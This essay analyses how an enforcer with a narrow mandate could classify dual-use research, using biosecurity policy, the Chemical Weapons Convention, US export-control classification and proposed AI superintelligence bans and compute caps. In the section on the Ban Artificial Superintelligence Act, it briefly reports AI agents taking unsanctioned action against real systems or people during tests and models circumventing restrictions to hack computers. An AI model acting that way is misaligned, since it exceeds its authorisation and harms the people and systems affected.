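# How an enforcer with a narrow mandate should classify ambiguous dual-use research

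## What the enforcer has to decide, and why some research is hard to classify

Dual-use research is work whose methods or results can serve both a permitted purpose and a banned or harmful one. The term is common in biology, where, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) explained, it covers studies of dangerous pathogens whose results could help someone make a bioweapon. The same difficulty arises with computer chips and artificial intelligence. Governments restrict some dual-use research, and an enforcer must apply the restriction to individual projects, many of which serve both purposes.

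Suppose a team studies why a neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting many internal weights, gives wrong answers on a certain kind of input. The team traces the fault to the way training updates the weights and finds a change that fixes it. The change also lets the network reach its old level of performance at half the training cost. The team wanted a more reliable system and got one, but it also found a way for any developer to build a stronger system on the same budget.

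Suppose the law in that country bans capability research, meaning research that makes AI systems generally more capable or makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach, and one body's only job is to stop such research. What should that body do about this team?

Halving the computation needed for training matters. If the law also caps the computation that anyone may spend on training, a developer who adopts the change can stay under the cap and still build a system that used to need twice the permitted amount. Ten such findings would cut the computation needed about a thousandfold. Yet stopping the project would also end the study of failures, which the law does not ban. The best first step is probably to split the project, so that the diagnosis of the fault can continue while someone looks harder at the training change. That works only if the two parts can be separated, and they may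 not be, because any competent reader could learn how to make the change from a good enough explanation of the fault.

### The enforcer, its mandate and the gray zone

An enforcer is the body or system that decides whether work falls under a ban and acts on the decision. It may be a human agency, such as a licensing office, or an AI monitor that reads research plans and computing logs. Its mandate is the limited task and powers that the law or treaty gives it. In the example, the mandate has a single item. The enforcer is not tasked with promoting safety research or judging whether cheaper neural networks would benefit the world on balance.

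The gray zone is the set of projects that informed people classify differently even when they apply the same rule in good faith. A rough way to measure it is to give ten qualified reviewers with no stake in the outcome the same file and the same rule, and count how many choose each classification.

Dual-use work often lies outside the gray zone. If a rule bans every experiment meant to make a virus spread more easily between mammals, an experiment with that aim is banned even if it might lead to a vaccine, and the ten reviewers would agree. Better drafting can therefore shrink the gray zone even though the research remains just as dual-use.

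### Three sources of doubt

Reviewers split for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one kind of doubt can be useless for another.

Some research is hard to classify because the rule is vague. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the restricted areas include training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for highly capable systems. People could agree that a method cuts those resources by exactly half and still disagree about whether that is dramatic. A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, raises the same problem with AI that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), thought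 it debatable whether doubling the pace at which one company's models improve would qualify. More measurement can't settle such a dispute, so someone with authority has to choose, by putting a number in the rule, publishing worked examples or issuing a ruling that later cases follow.

In other cases the rule is clear enough, but the enforcer lacks a fact. In December 2026 members of the US Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. A count, shipping records or an inspection of the data centre might locate the chips, but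 a sharper definition of "export" would not.

The missing fact can also be as ordinary as who paid for the research. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, Boston University officials said a pathogen study that critics had questioned fell outside federal rules because no federal money paid for it. An enforcer can check a claim like that with grant records alone.

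The hardest doubt to resolve concerns results that nobody, including the researchers, can foresee. Before the neural network team began, its proposal described a study of failures, and an inspector with access to every file would have found only that, because there was nothing else to find yet. US officials met this problem in 2014, when they told universities to watch their own pathogen research for danger. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office explained that new concerns may arise as studies progress after the government's review (Medical Xpress, 2014).

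An enforcer can help by permitting the work only while it stays as described and requiring researchers to stop and report when it changes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which sets the current US rules for risky biology, requires scientists to halt at once and notify their funder within 24 hours if their work may unexpectedly meet the definition of banned research.

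An enforcer that confuses these doubts wastes effort or does harm. If it responds to a vague rule with more inspections, it collects files but still doesn't know how to classify the research. If it treats every unforeseeable result as grounds for a ban, it will end up banning research in general, since surprise is a normal part of research.

The neural network project raises all three doubts together:

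- Whether a halving is large enough to count is a question about the rule, and needs a ruling.
- Whether the halving is real, or an accident of the way the team measured it, is a question of fact. Somebody can rerun the tests.
- Whether the saving will persist in networks a thousand times larger is something that perhaps nobody knows yet. The enforcer can require the team to come back before it tries.

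### Two errors and three outputs

An enforcer can err by allowing work that the ban covers (false clearance) or by stopping work that it does not cover (false prohibition). The same vague rule can lead to both errors, depending on who applies it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, said that the ways of implementing the 2026 US biology rules "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

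The enforcer needs to be able to clear a project, prohibit it, or refer it for a fuller review. Prohibiting a project stops it, but clearing it means only that this ban does not block it; the work may still be unwise, or illegal for some other reason. Referral is for doubtful cases, where the enforcer would otherwise have to guess whether to clear or prohibit.

An enforcer refers a project when it cannot yet tell which of the rule's legal categories the project belongs to. Nobody may do prohibited research, and people may do controlled research only under monitoring, review or licence. Referral is easy to confuse with the controlled category, but an enforcer does not need to refer a project that is clearly controlled or clearly prohibited.

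Referral can also do harm, because it causes delay. If the work must wait, a referral with no deadline is a prohibition in practice. US funding agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 because they might involve dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. According to a Chinese account of the dispute, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), those projects were to stay paused after the new rules came out. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and agencies had also halted some antibody work with no direct link to a pathogen. Some of these pauses may be false prohibitions, but nobody can say which until the reviews take place, and the laboratories lose the time either way. If the work continues during the review, a slow referral amounts to a clearance, and the result may be out before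 the reviewers have met.

### Why a narrow mandate makes both errors matter

An agency with a broad mandate can make up for some of its mistakes. If it wrongly stops a useful study, it can fund another, and if it wrongly clears a risky method, it can regulate the products that follow. A narrow enforcer can only clear projects or stop them. When it wrongly clears one, it fails at its only job, and it usually cannot undo the failure because nobody can recall a method once others have read it.

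A false prohibition is a different kind of failure, because the enforcer stops work the legislature did not ban and so extends the ban on its own authority. It cannot defend the decision by citing some good that resulted, since nobody gave it a mandate to do good in general. If false prohibitions are repeated often enough, they become mandate creep, meaning that the enforcer covers more than its mandate was adopted to stop. Repeated false clearances lead to mandate erosion, in which pressure or evasion shrinks the enforcer's coverage until the ban no longer prevents what it was adopted to prevent.

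The size of the possible harm should affect how much doubt is enough to hold a project back, but even a catastrophic risk doesn't justify any number of false prohibitions to avoid one false clearance. Covered work tends to be rare, so even a low error rate can stop more permitted projects than prohibited ones. Medical Xpress reported that when US officials checked a few hundred projects on 15 dangerous pathogens, only a handful met the criteria for special attention. If a rule covered five of 300 projects, a reviewer who caught all five but wrongly stopped 5 percent of the other 295 would stop about 15 permitted projects, or three for each prohibited one.

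Scientists who see permitted work blocked have reason to describe their own work evasively, move it abroad or lobby against the ban, all of which make false clearance more likely later. The blocked work can also be part of the defence against the danger the ban is meant to prevent. The American Society for Microbiology made this complaint about the 2026 biology rules, warning in a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that closing down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society is not neutral, since it represents the scientists who would lose funding. But the same argument applies to the neural network team, because a ban on capability research that also ends the study of why AI systems fail removes one way of making those systems safe.

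### Where the evidence comes from

Under export control, a government lists sensitive goods, such as machine tools, sensors and advanced chips, and the technical know-how for making them. An exporter needs a licence to send anything listed to certain places or people. Officials have classified items with both civilian and military uses this way for decades, so export control offers the longest record of routine classification. The lists keep changing. A Senate bill from April 2026, which BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists as in committee, would require licences for exporting certain chips. The comparison with research is limited because a chip has a specification that an official can check, and a research idea often has none.

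Biosecurity review decides which experiments a government will fund or a laboratory may do. It is closer to the neural network team's problem, because reviewers have to judge results that do not exist yet. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the July 2026 US policy starts from the potential consequences of the research, whereas earlier US frameworks started from a limited list of pathogens. The policy sorts projects roughly as set out above, with a funding ban for some work and independent review for work that might fall under the ban. Its reach is limited because its prohibitions are tied to federal funding, and it is too new to have much of a record.

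As of early December 2026, bans on research toward superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, exist only as proposals. MIRI's text is a model treaty between the United States and China, which neither country has adopted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Reason reported that by November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a temporary ban on it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive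 AI* (2026).

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. They identified the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the first to address recursive self-improvement directly. It would let a federal body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. These texts are good evidence about wording, but nobody has yet enforced a rule of this kind against a real project, so evidence about how enforcers behave has to come from export control and biosecurity.

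### The steps in order

1. Lawmakers or treaty parties write a boundary that an enforcer can apply before harm occurs.
2. The enforcer sorts each project by asking the same questions in the same order.
3. It checks for an exemption, a stated category such as published basic research that stays outside the ban whatever its subject matter.
4. It forecasts what the remaining work is likely to produce.
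5. It clears, refers or prohibits, according to the doubt that remains and the cost of each error.
6. If an AI monitor does part of the sorting, people test its classifications against their own.
7. Outsiders check that the enforcer's coverage is neither growing nor shrinking.

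## Writing a boundary that can be applied before harm occurs

Drafters can define banned work in five main ways: by listing it, by setting a numerical limit, by its purpose, by what the resulting system can do, or by the harm that follows. Each gives the enforcer something different to look for, and the enforcer can act in time only if that thing is visible early. An inspector can read a planned training budget in a proposal, but not the eventual outcome.

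### Lists and purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a purpose rule. The list has three schedules of toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. To apply the list, an inspector needs a sample and an instrument that can identify it, and two competent chemists will nearly always agree on the result.

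Lists fail when someone makes something the drafters left out. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include them when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Member states agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. A list of banned AI methods would probably go out of date faster, since trying a new way of training a network doesn't require a chemical plant.

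Novichoks were still illegal as weapons in the meantime, because the convention's definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on the schedules. It covers every toxic chemical and precursor except those intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is on no schedule, and waterworks keep tonnes of it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when attackers drop it on a town in a barrel bomb, as happened in the Syrian civil war.

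An enforcer cannot see intent, but the words about types and quantities let an inspector infer purpose from physical facts. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent. If it holds fifty kilograms, its stated purpose doesn't explain the stock.

Research rarely leaves that kind of evidence, because ideas can't be counted or weighed. The neural network team described earlier sincerely meant to make a system more reliable, so a rule based only on purpose would clear its project. Anyone who read the results could then use the cheaper training method for something else. A purpose rule therefore works better for a stockpile, which stays with its owner, than for knowledge. It also gives people a reason to state an acceptable purpose even when it isn't their real one.

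A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, presumes intent so that the enforcer does not have to prove it. Under the treaty's *Article II*, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". But the case then depends on whether the developer broke the training limits, and the purpose adds little except a name for the offence.

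### Why an outcome comes too late

The same article defines superintelligence by an outcome, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, criticized bans based on this kind of definition in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. She argued that if a law identifies what it bans only by the final result, the enforcer can't apply the law until that result has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

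If a law bans AI that *could* cause extinction, an enforcer could act on a forecast before any harm occurs. But the definition names nothing the enforcer can measure to support that forecast. Developers will reply that their own systems would never cause extinction, and the law names no test that can settle the dispute.

Outcome rules can work where it is acceptable to act after harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so an enforcer has to show that someone was harmed or probably would be. Hernandez pointed out that the Act's bans apply to selling, deploying or using such systems, so a company may still build them internally. She also noted that the main penalty is a fine. She expected an AGI ban to copy this model, and companies to treat the fines as a business cost and work right up to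 the legal limit, as multinationals do when they avoid tax. In her view, a ban that companies "80% avoided" would be useless.

Part of her remedy is strict liability, under which a developer who crosses the line is liable regardless of intent or care. Her precedents support this only in part. European regulators can fine a company for weak data security before any data leaks, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the company must have been at least negligent. US export law allows civil penalties without proof of intent, but prison requires a wilful violation. These laws support imposing liability before harm occurs, but they give less support for punishing a developer who was not at fault, and least of all for sending one to prison.

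The other part is crisp thresholds. Hernandez wrote that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning specific precursors:

- nuclear tests of any yield
- 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium
- missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres

The numbers are real, but most of them don't define what is banned. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material could make a bomb. A country can hold nine kilograms of plutonium under inspection without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the spread of nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. The missile figures come from an export arrangement among supplier countries. Nuclear control therefore combines a broad ban with precise numbers that help inspectors decide where to look, and an AI ban could do the same.

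One commenter replied to Hernandez that few people may be proposing outcome bans, since most proposals the commenter had heard of limit computing power. Hernandez conceded that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had heard outcome language mainly from campaigners.

Another commenter warned that a rule can be precise about the wrong thing. Hernandez had cited the definitions in the 1994 US assault weapons ban, which named particular guns and features, as an example of how to make a ban legally clear. The commenter answered that some of those features were largely cosmetic, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. An inspector could easily apply those parts of the ban and still do little about gun deaths. The commenter preferred a long list of forbidden steps plus a catch-all for any new route to superintelligence, with the leaders of the United States and China frightened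 enough to enforce it. Hernandez thought a ban would fail this way, because companies tell their lawyers to find a way around the written text.

A third suggestion reversed the burden of proof, so that every AI system counts as AGI unless it verifiably can't be. Somebody objected that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. The best answer in the thread was that simple tests can rule out most things. For example, nothing that weighs less than a kilogram or is made of paper can be a complete nuclear weapon. An AI law could use such tests to clear plainly safe work quickly, although nobody knows what the equivalent of a critical mass is for AI.

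### Capabilities, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Hernandez gave examples of precursor capabilities to ban, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. Few laws take this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that in the places it studied, which host no leading AI developer, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

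The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would target capabilities directly. It has three layers:

1. It would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
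2. It would ban any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, as Reason quoted it, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
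3. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and its rules in place.

To apply the first two layers, an enforcer has to test a system that already exists, at least in part, and decide which humans to compare it with. A model might beat the average adult in most domains but lose to the best specialist in nearly all of them, so the choice of comparison would reverse the result.

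Small changes in wording matter a great deal here. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of their plan, targeted AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Because of the word "match", a prosecutor could have cited Brockman's statement as evidence against OpenAI. The later definition is stricter because it requires a system to beat humans in most domains.

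Schlangen objected in Reason that AI already in use fits the description. His best evidence came from the sponsors, whose press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He thought it debatable whether the pace of improvement had doubled. That estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and covered Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Independent evidence supports the point about hacking and similar conduct. Schwab and colleagues noted that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests.

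The objection succeeds against the second layer. One could exclude today's models by reading "automate the process" as the whole process, from choosing a question to checking the answer, and arguing that they still need people for some of it. That reading would make the sponsors' own description of today's models wrong. Other traits apply to much less capable systems. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives humans, on a literal reading of the phrase. The objection is weaker against the first layer, because hacking skill and faster research don't show that a model beats humans in most domains.

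The sponsors may want the bill to cover today's strongest models, since they cited those models' abilities as reasons for it. Roll Call reported Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with stopping the leading ones. The overlap between the layers is a more serious flaw. If most frontier models already show a listed trait, the second layer prohibits them, and the temporary pause in the third would apply to few of them. A developer could not tell whether to wait for the new department's rules or destroy its model.

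That uncertainty matters more because the penalties are severe. Cappelletti reported that they run to 20 years in prison in some cases, rather than the affordable fines Hernandez feared. Reason reported that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so criminal liability is not strict. A researcher who can't tell what "could lead to" covers will stay far away from it, and permitted work will stop without any decision by the enforcer.

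All three layers concern AI systems, but the enforcer in the earlier example has to classify research. If the neural network team worked with small models that showed none of the listed traits, these bans would not cover its work, even though its method could make the next banned system cheaper to build.

### What a limit on computing power misses

A numerical limit is easier for the enforcer to check. MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) to accompany its draft treaty. The report proposes measuring training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller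 ones would need neither.

An enforcer can estimate the FLOP in a run by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. The agreement would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Article II puts the speed of one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. Running at half speed, the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring would take about 15 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

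Scher and colleagues chose low limits on training compute because, as they acknowledged, nobody knows where the danger starts. MIRI's upper threshold, above which training would be prohibited, is 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both already public in 2025, took roughly four and five times that amount. The Sanders–Casar pause starts at 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26.

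Even a well-chosen cap has the gap that the neural network team's discovery exposed. As a rough model, suppose a system's ability depends on C × E, where C is the computation spent on training and E is the efficiency of the training method, set at 1 on the day the ban begins. The cap limits C but not E. Once E reaches 4, a developer can train a system as capable as DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the cap. Once E reaches 100, a 10^24 run can do what used to take 10^26. If E doubled every year, it would reach 100 in less than seven years.

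If the enforcer kept lowering the cap to compensate, the cap would be near 10^22 after those seven years. Training at that level once needed no approval, and the cap would forbid a great deal of ordinary work.

Researchers can also raise E without a large training run, by testing an idea on small networks, below every threshold, and publishing it. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem in steps before they answer. One commenter on Hernandez's post recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced its first one, university researchers could add this ability to an existing model for under $5,000. A cap on computing power would barely have affected that work. Scher and colleagues therefore added restrictions on research itself, which an enforcer would find the hardest part of the agreement to apply.

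### Two drafts of Article VIII

The drafts on Yudkowsky and Soares's website and in the MIRI report each have an Article VIII on restricted research, but they set the boundary in very different places.

The website's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts:

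- training methods that are decentralised or suited to consumer hardware
- research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body then sorts all restricted research into Controlled research and Banned research (the treaty's term for prohibited work). It may amend these categories.

The report's version is narrower. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or that would undermine verification of the agreement, and they would permit application-specific research, meaning work on AI for one particular use. Decentralised training falls under both drafts, because it would help developers hide from inspectors. Other projects change category, or at least become harder to place:

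| Project | Website draft | Report draft |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of rule-based program, with no machine learning, for checking tax returns | Restricted, as a paradigm beyond machine learning | Permitted, as application-specific |
| A better way for frontier models to split Welsh text into units, which trims training costs by 2 percent | Restricted, since any gain in efficiency counts | Probably permitted, since the gain is small |
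| A training method for tumour-scanning software that would also speed up frontier models | Restricted | Unclear, because the application is specific and the method is general |
| The neural network team's change, which halves training costs | Restricted | Probably restricted, with room to argue about "materially" |
| A set of prompts that lets an existing model run AI experiments by itself | Outside the five categories, because Article II excludes prompting | Restricted if it materially advances toward superintelligence |

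The last row shows a case that the broader draft misses and the narrower one may catch. Article II on the website covers methods that change a model's internal weights, so it does not cover a developer who makes a model far more useful without retraining it. Lists usually have this weakness, even in a text that seems to cover nearly everything.

For most training research, though, the website draft is easier to apply, because reviewers only have to agree that a method improves something, and they usually would. But a very large share of machine-learning research consists of small improvements, so the draft covers thousands of modest projects. It doesn't prohibit them all, because the international body can leave them in the Controlled category. However, the article contains no test for telling Controlled work from Banned work, so the drafters have left that hard judgment to officials.

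The hardest part of applying the report's draft is judging what "materially" means. Ten qualified reviewers could agree on every measurement in the tumour project and still disagree about how to classify it. The wording also gives people a reason to divide their work into small pieces. Ten successive improvements of 7 percent nearly double efficiency, though none of them looks material alone. The report's draft is still the better model for an enforcer with a narrow mandate, because a tax program has no obvious connection to superintelligence and a ban that covered it would lose credibility. But the enforcer would have to count related improvements together, and someone would have to specify how large a total is material.

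### When to write a rule and when to leave a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a judge or official settles it afterwards. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, since lawmakers have to decide in advance what should count, but less to follow and apply, since each driver and judge doesn't have to work it out again.

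Whether a precise definition is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on the number of similar cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise definition of some class of research costs $2 million to work out and a vague one costs $200,000. Classifying each project costs $5,000 under the precise definition and $50,000 under the vague one. The precise definition saves $45,000 a project, so it repays the extra $1.8 million after 40 projects. If only three ever come up, most of the extra money is wasted. The precise definition may also fail to repay its cost if the projects vary widely, because 40 projects of different kinds might need 40 separate clauses.

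So rare and varied cases favour a standard, but high stakes complicate this. People can obey a standard only as well as they can predict how someone will later apply it, and with AI research a wrong prediction could do irreversible harm. A cautious researcher may make the opposite mistake and give up permitted work. Kaplow's analysis includes these effects on behaviour as well as the legal costs. When each mistake does great harm, a rule can be worth writing for even a handful of cases, but only if the drafters know enough to write a good one, which they don't for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

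A licence helps because the licensing body can decide after the legislature has written the law but before the research begins. It therefore doesn't have to foresee every method or wait for harm, whereas under Kaplow's standard the official decides after the driver has driven. If the body publishes its rulings and follows them, the standard gradually becomes a rule, as Kaplow observed of precedent in the courts. The website's Article VIII partly provides for this by requiring its international body to answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies.

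A lawyer in Tokyo gave Hernandez Japan's tax authority as a working example of an enforcer that relies on standards. By the lawyer's account, the authority keeps its limits ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to company lawyers' questions and stands by those answers unless someone exploits a loophole in them in bad faith. The lawyer admitted that this approach risks corruption and instability, but credited the authority's professionalism with preventing both. Hernandez replied that she couldn't see it working from a European position without strict liability, and that companies might move their most dangerous projects abroad.

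An enforcer with a narrow mandate can extend a ban to almost anything if it may punish violations of the ban's "spirit". Its overreach may also be harder to reverse than a tax authority's, which can be corrected with a refund. The discretion is safer if the enforcer may use it only to refer or refuse a project in advance, and may punish only people who broke a published rule or went ahead without a ruling they knew they needed.

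Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent conduct also applies to AI research. Prohibited projects may be few, but the enforcer also has to classify the permitted ones, and thousands of those are alike. A one-line rule could clear any study that only measures how an existing model behaves, without changing the model or making it more useful. New training methods vary more, so drafters would do better to write a standard for them and require a ruling before the work starts.

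## Asking the questions in a fixed order: how export control classifies an item

US export control combines precise rules with looser standards, and officials tell exporters which to apply first. The State Department licenses military goods on the munitions list in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military goods under the Export Administration Regulations and their Commerce Control List.

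Classifying an item means finding the control-list entry that describes it. The entry and the destination together usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Most listed goods are therefore controlled rather than prohibited.

### Six steps, with the buyer last

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* gives the current sequence. The exporter first checks whether another agency has jurisdiction. If the munitions list describes the item, the State Department controls it and the exporter has no need to open the Commerce list. Otherwise there are six steps:

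1. Find the likely category, such as electronics or aerospace, from the item's general characteristics.
2. Find the product group within that category. Equipment, materials, software and technology have separate groups.
3. Check the entries for military goods and spacecraft that the State Department used to control. These override every other entry on the list.
4. If none of them names the item, check whether it is a part "specially designed" for something they cover.
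5. Check the remaining entries one by one.
6. If nothing fits, label the item EAR99, meaning that the regulations cover it but no entry describes it. It may still need a licence because of its destination, its user or its use.

Many entries depend on measurements. One covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. A valve must meet all three conditions, so a 4-millimetre valve falls outside that entry regardless of who the buyer is.

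The buyer matters only at the end, when catch-all controls can require a licence because of an item's expected use or user even if no list entry does. One of them covers certain infrared cameras when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that they are going to a military user. In comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016), one respondent complained that the same security camera would need a licence for a military installation but not for a factory. The Bureau kept the distinction, partly because "military end user" is a defined term. Other controls apply to named buyers, whom an exporter can look up on the Entity List to see which items need a licence and how officials will review the application.

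The camera has the same classification in both sales. Concern about the user adds a requirement to one sale without affecting other sales of that model. If officials began with the buyer, a doubtful customer could lead them to treat an ordinary camera as military, and that bad precedent would then apply to the next exporter of the same camera. Starting from suspicion also invites mandate creep, since almost any product is useful to somebody dangerous. Starting from trust in the customer is probably more dangerous, because the reviewer may stop before reading the specification.

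Some changes to the order are harmless. A company can screen its customers first because screening is quick, as long as it still asks the other questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) recommend some shortcuts within the steps that don't change the result. But an exporter who starts with the Commerce list may find a plausible entry for an item that the State Department controls, and so misclassify it.

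### What "specially designed" means

No list can include every hose and bracket in a fighter aircraft, so many entries also cover parts "specially designed" for the items they list. The phrase used to be very hard to apply. Exporters generally read it to cover any part whose form, fit or function had been changed, however slightly. The trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design pointed out that, taken to the extreme, this reading could bring a quarter-inch flat washer under munitions controls.

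A new definition of "specially designed" took effect in October 2013, and its first half is deliberately broad. An item of any kind is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry describes. A part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software is also specially designed if it is for use in or with a listed item.

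The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. The opener sends a coded signal, which someone could use to set off explosives. But it has a short range and basic coding, so it has none of the special properties of the listed firing equipment. A device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test.

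The wording about parts is far broader and, taken alone, would cover every screw in a military aircraft. The second half of the definition therefore releases a part that meets any one of six conditions:

- An official ruling has already placed it outside the "specially designed" entries.
- It is a fastener or similar small item, such as a washer, spring or wire.
- It is equivalent to a part used in a product that is already in production and is either unlisted or on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is a light form of control.
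- Its developer knew it would serve both listed products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones.
- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
- Its developer made it for unlisted products, or for a mixture of unlisted and lightly controlled ones.

The last three conditions depend on what the developer knew, which an enforcer can't observe. To get a release, the exporter therefore has to prove them with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. That makes it much harder to invent a civilian purpose afterwards. A part's history is irrelevant to the condition about equivalent parts, so a part that began in a weapon can qualify once the same part is in ordinary products.

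The Bureau also avoided subjective words such as "insignificant" and listed the small items by name. An exporter whose trivial part isn't on that list has to find another release.

### One fuel pump, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer takes a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft that is in production and adapts it for a military aircraft. The Bureau's FAQs use such a pump to explain what "equivalent" means, and the same example can also illustrate the whole sequence of questions.

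In this example, the munitions list doesn't describe the pump, and no military entry on the Commerce list names it. One of those entries does cover parts specially designed for military aircraft. The pump is for use in a military aircraft, so it meets the broad half of the definition of "specially designed." No earlier ruling covers the pump, and it isn't a fastener.

The answer then depends on what the engineers changed. If they altered the pump's shape only to fit the available space, it still has the same function and performance as the civil version, and the release for equivalent parts applies. If they also raised the fuel flow, the performance has changed and that release doesn't apply. Development records probably won't help, because they would show that the manufacturer made this version for a military aircraft.

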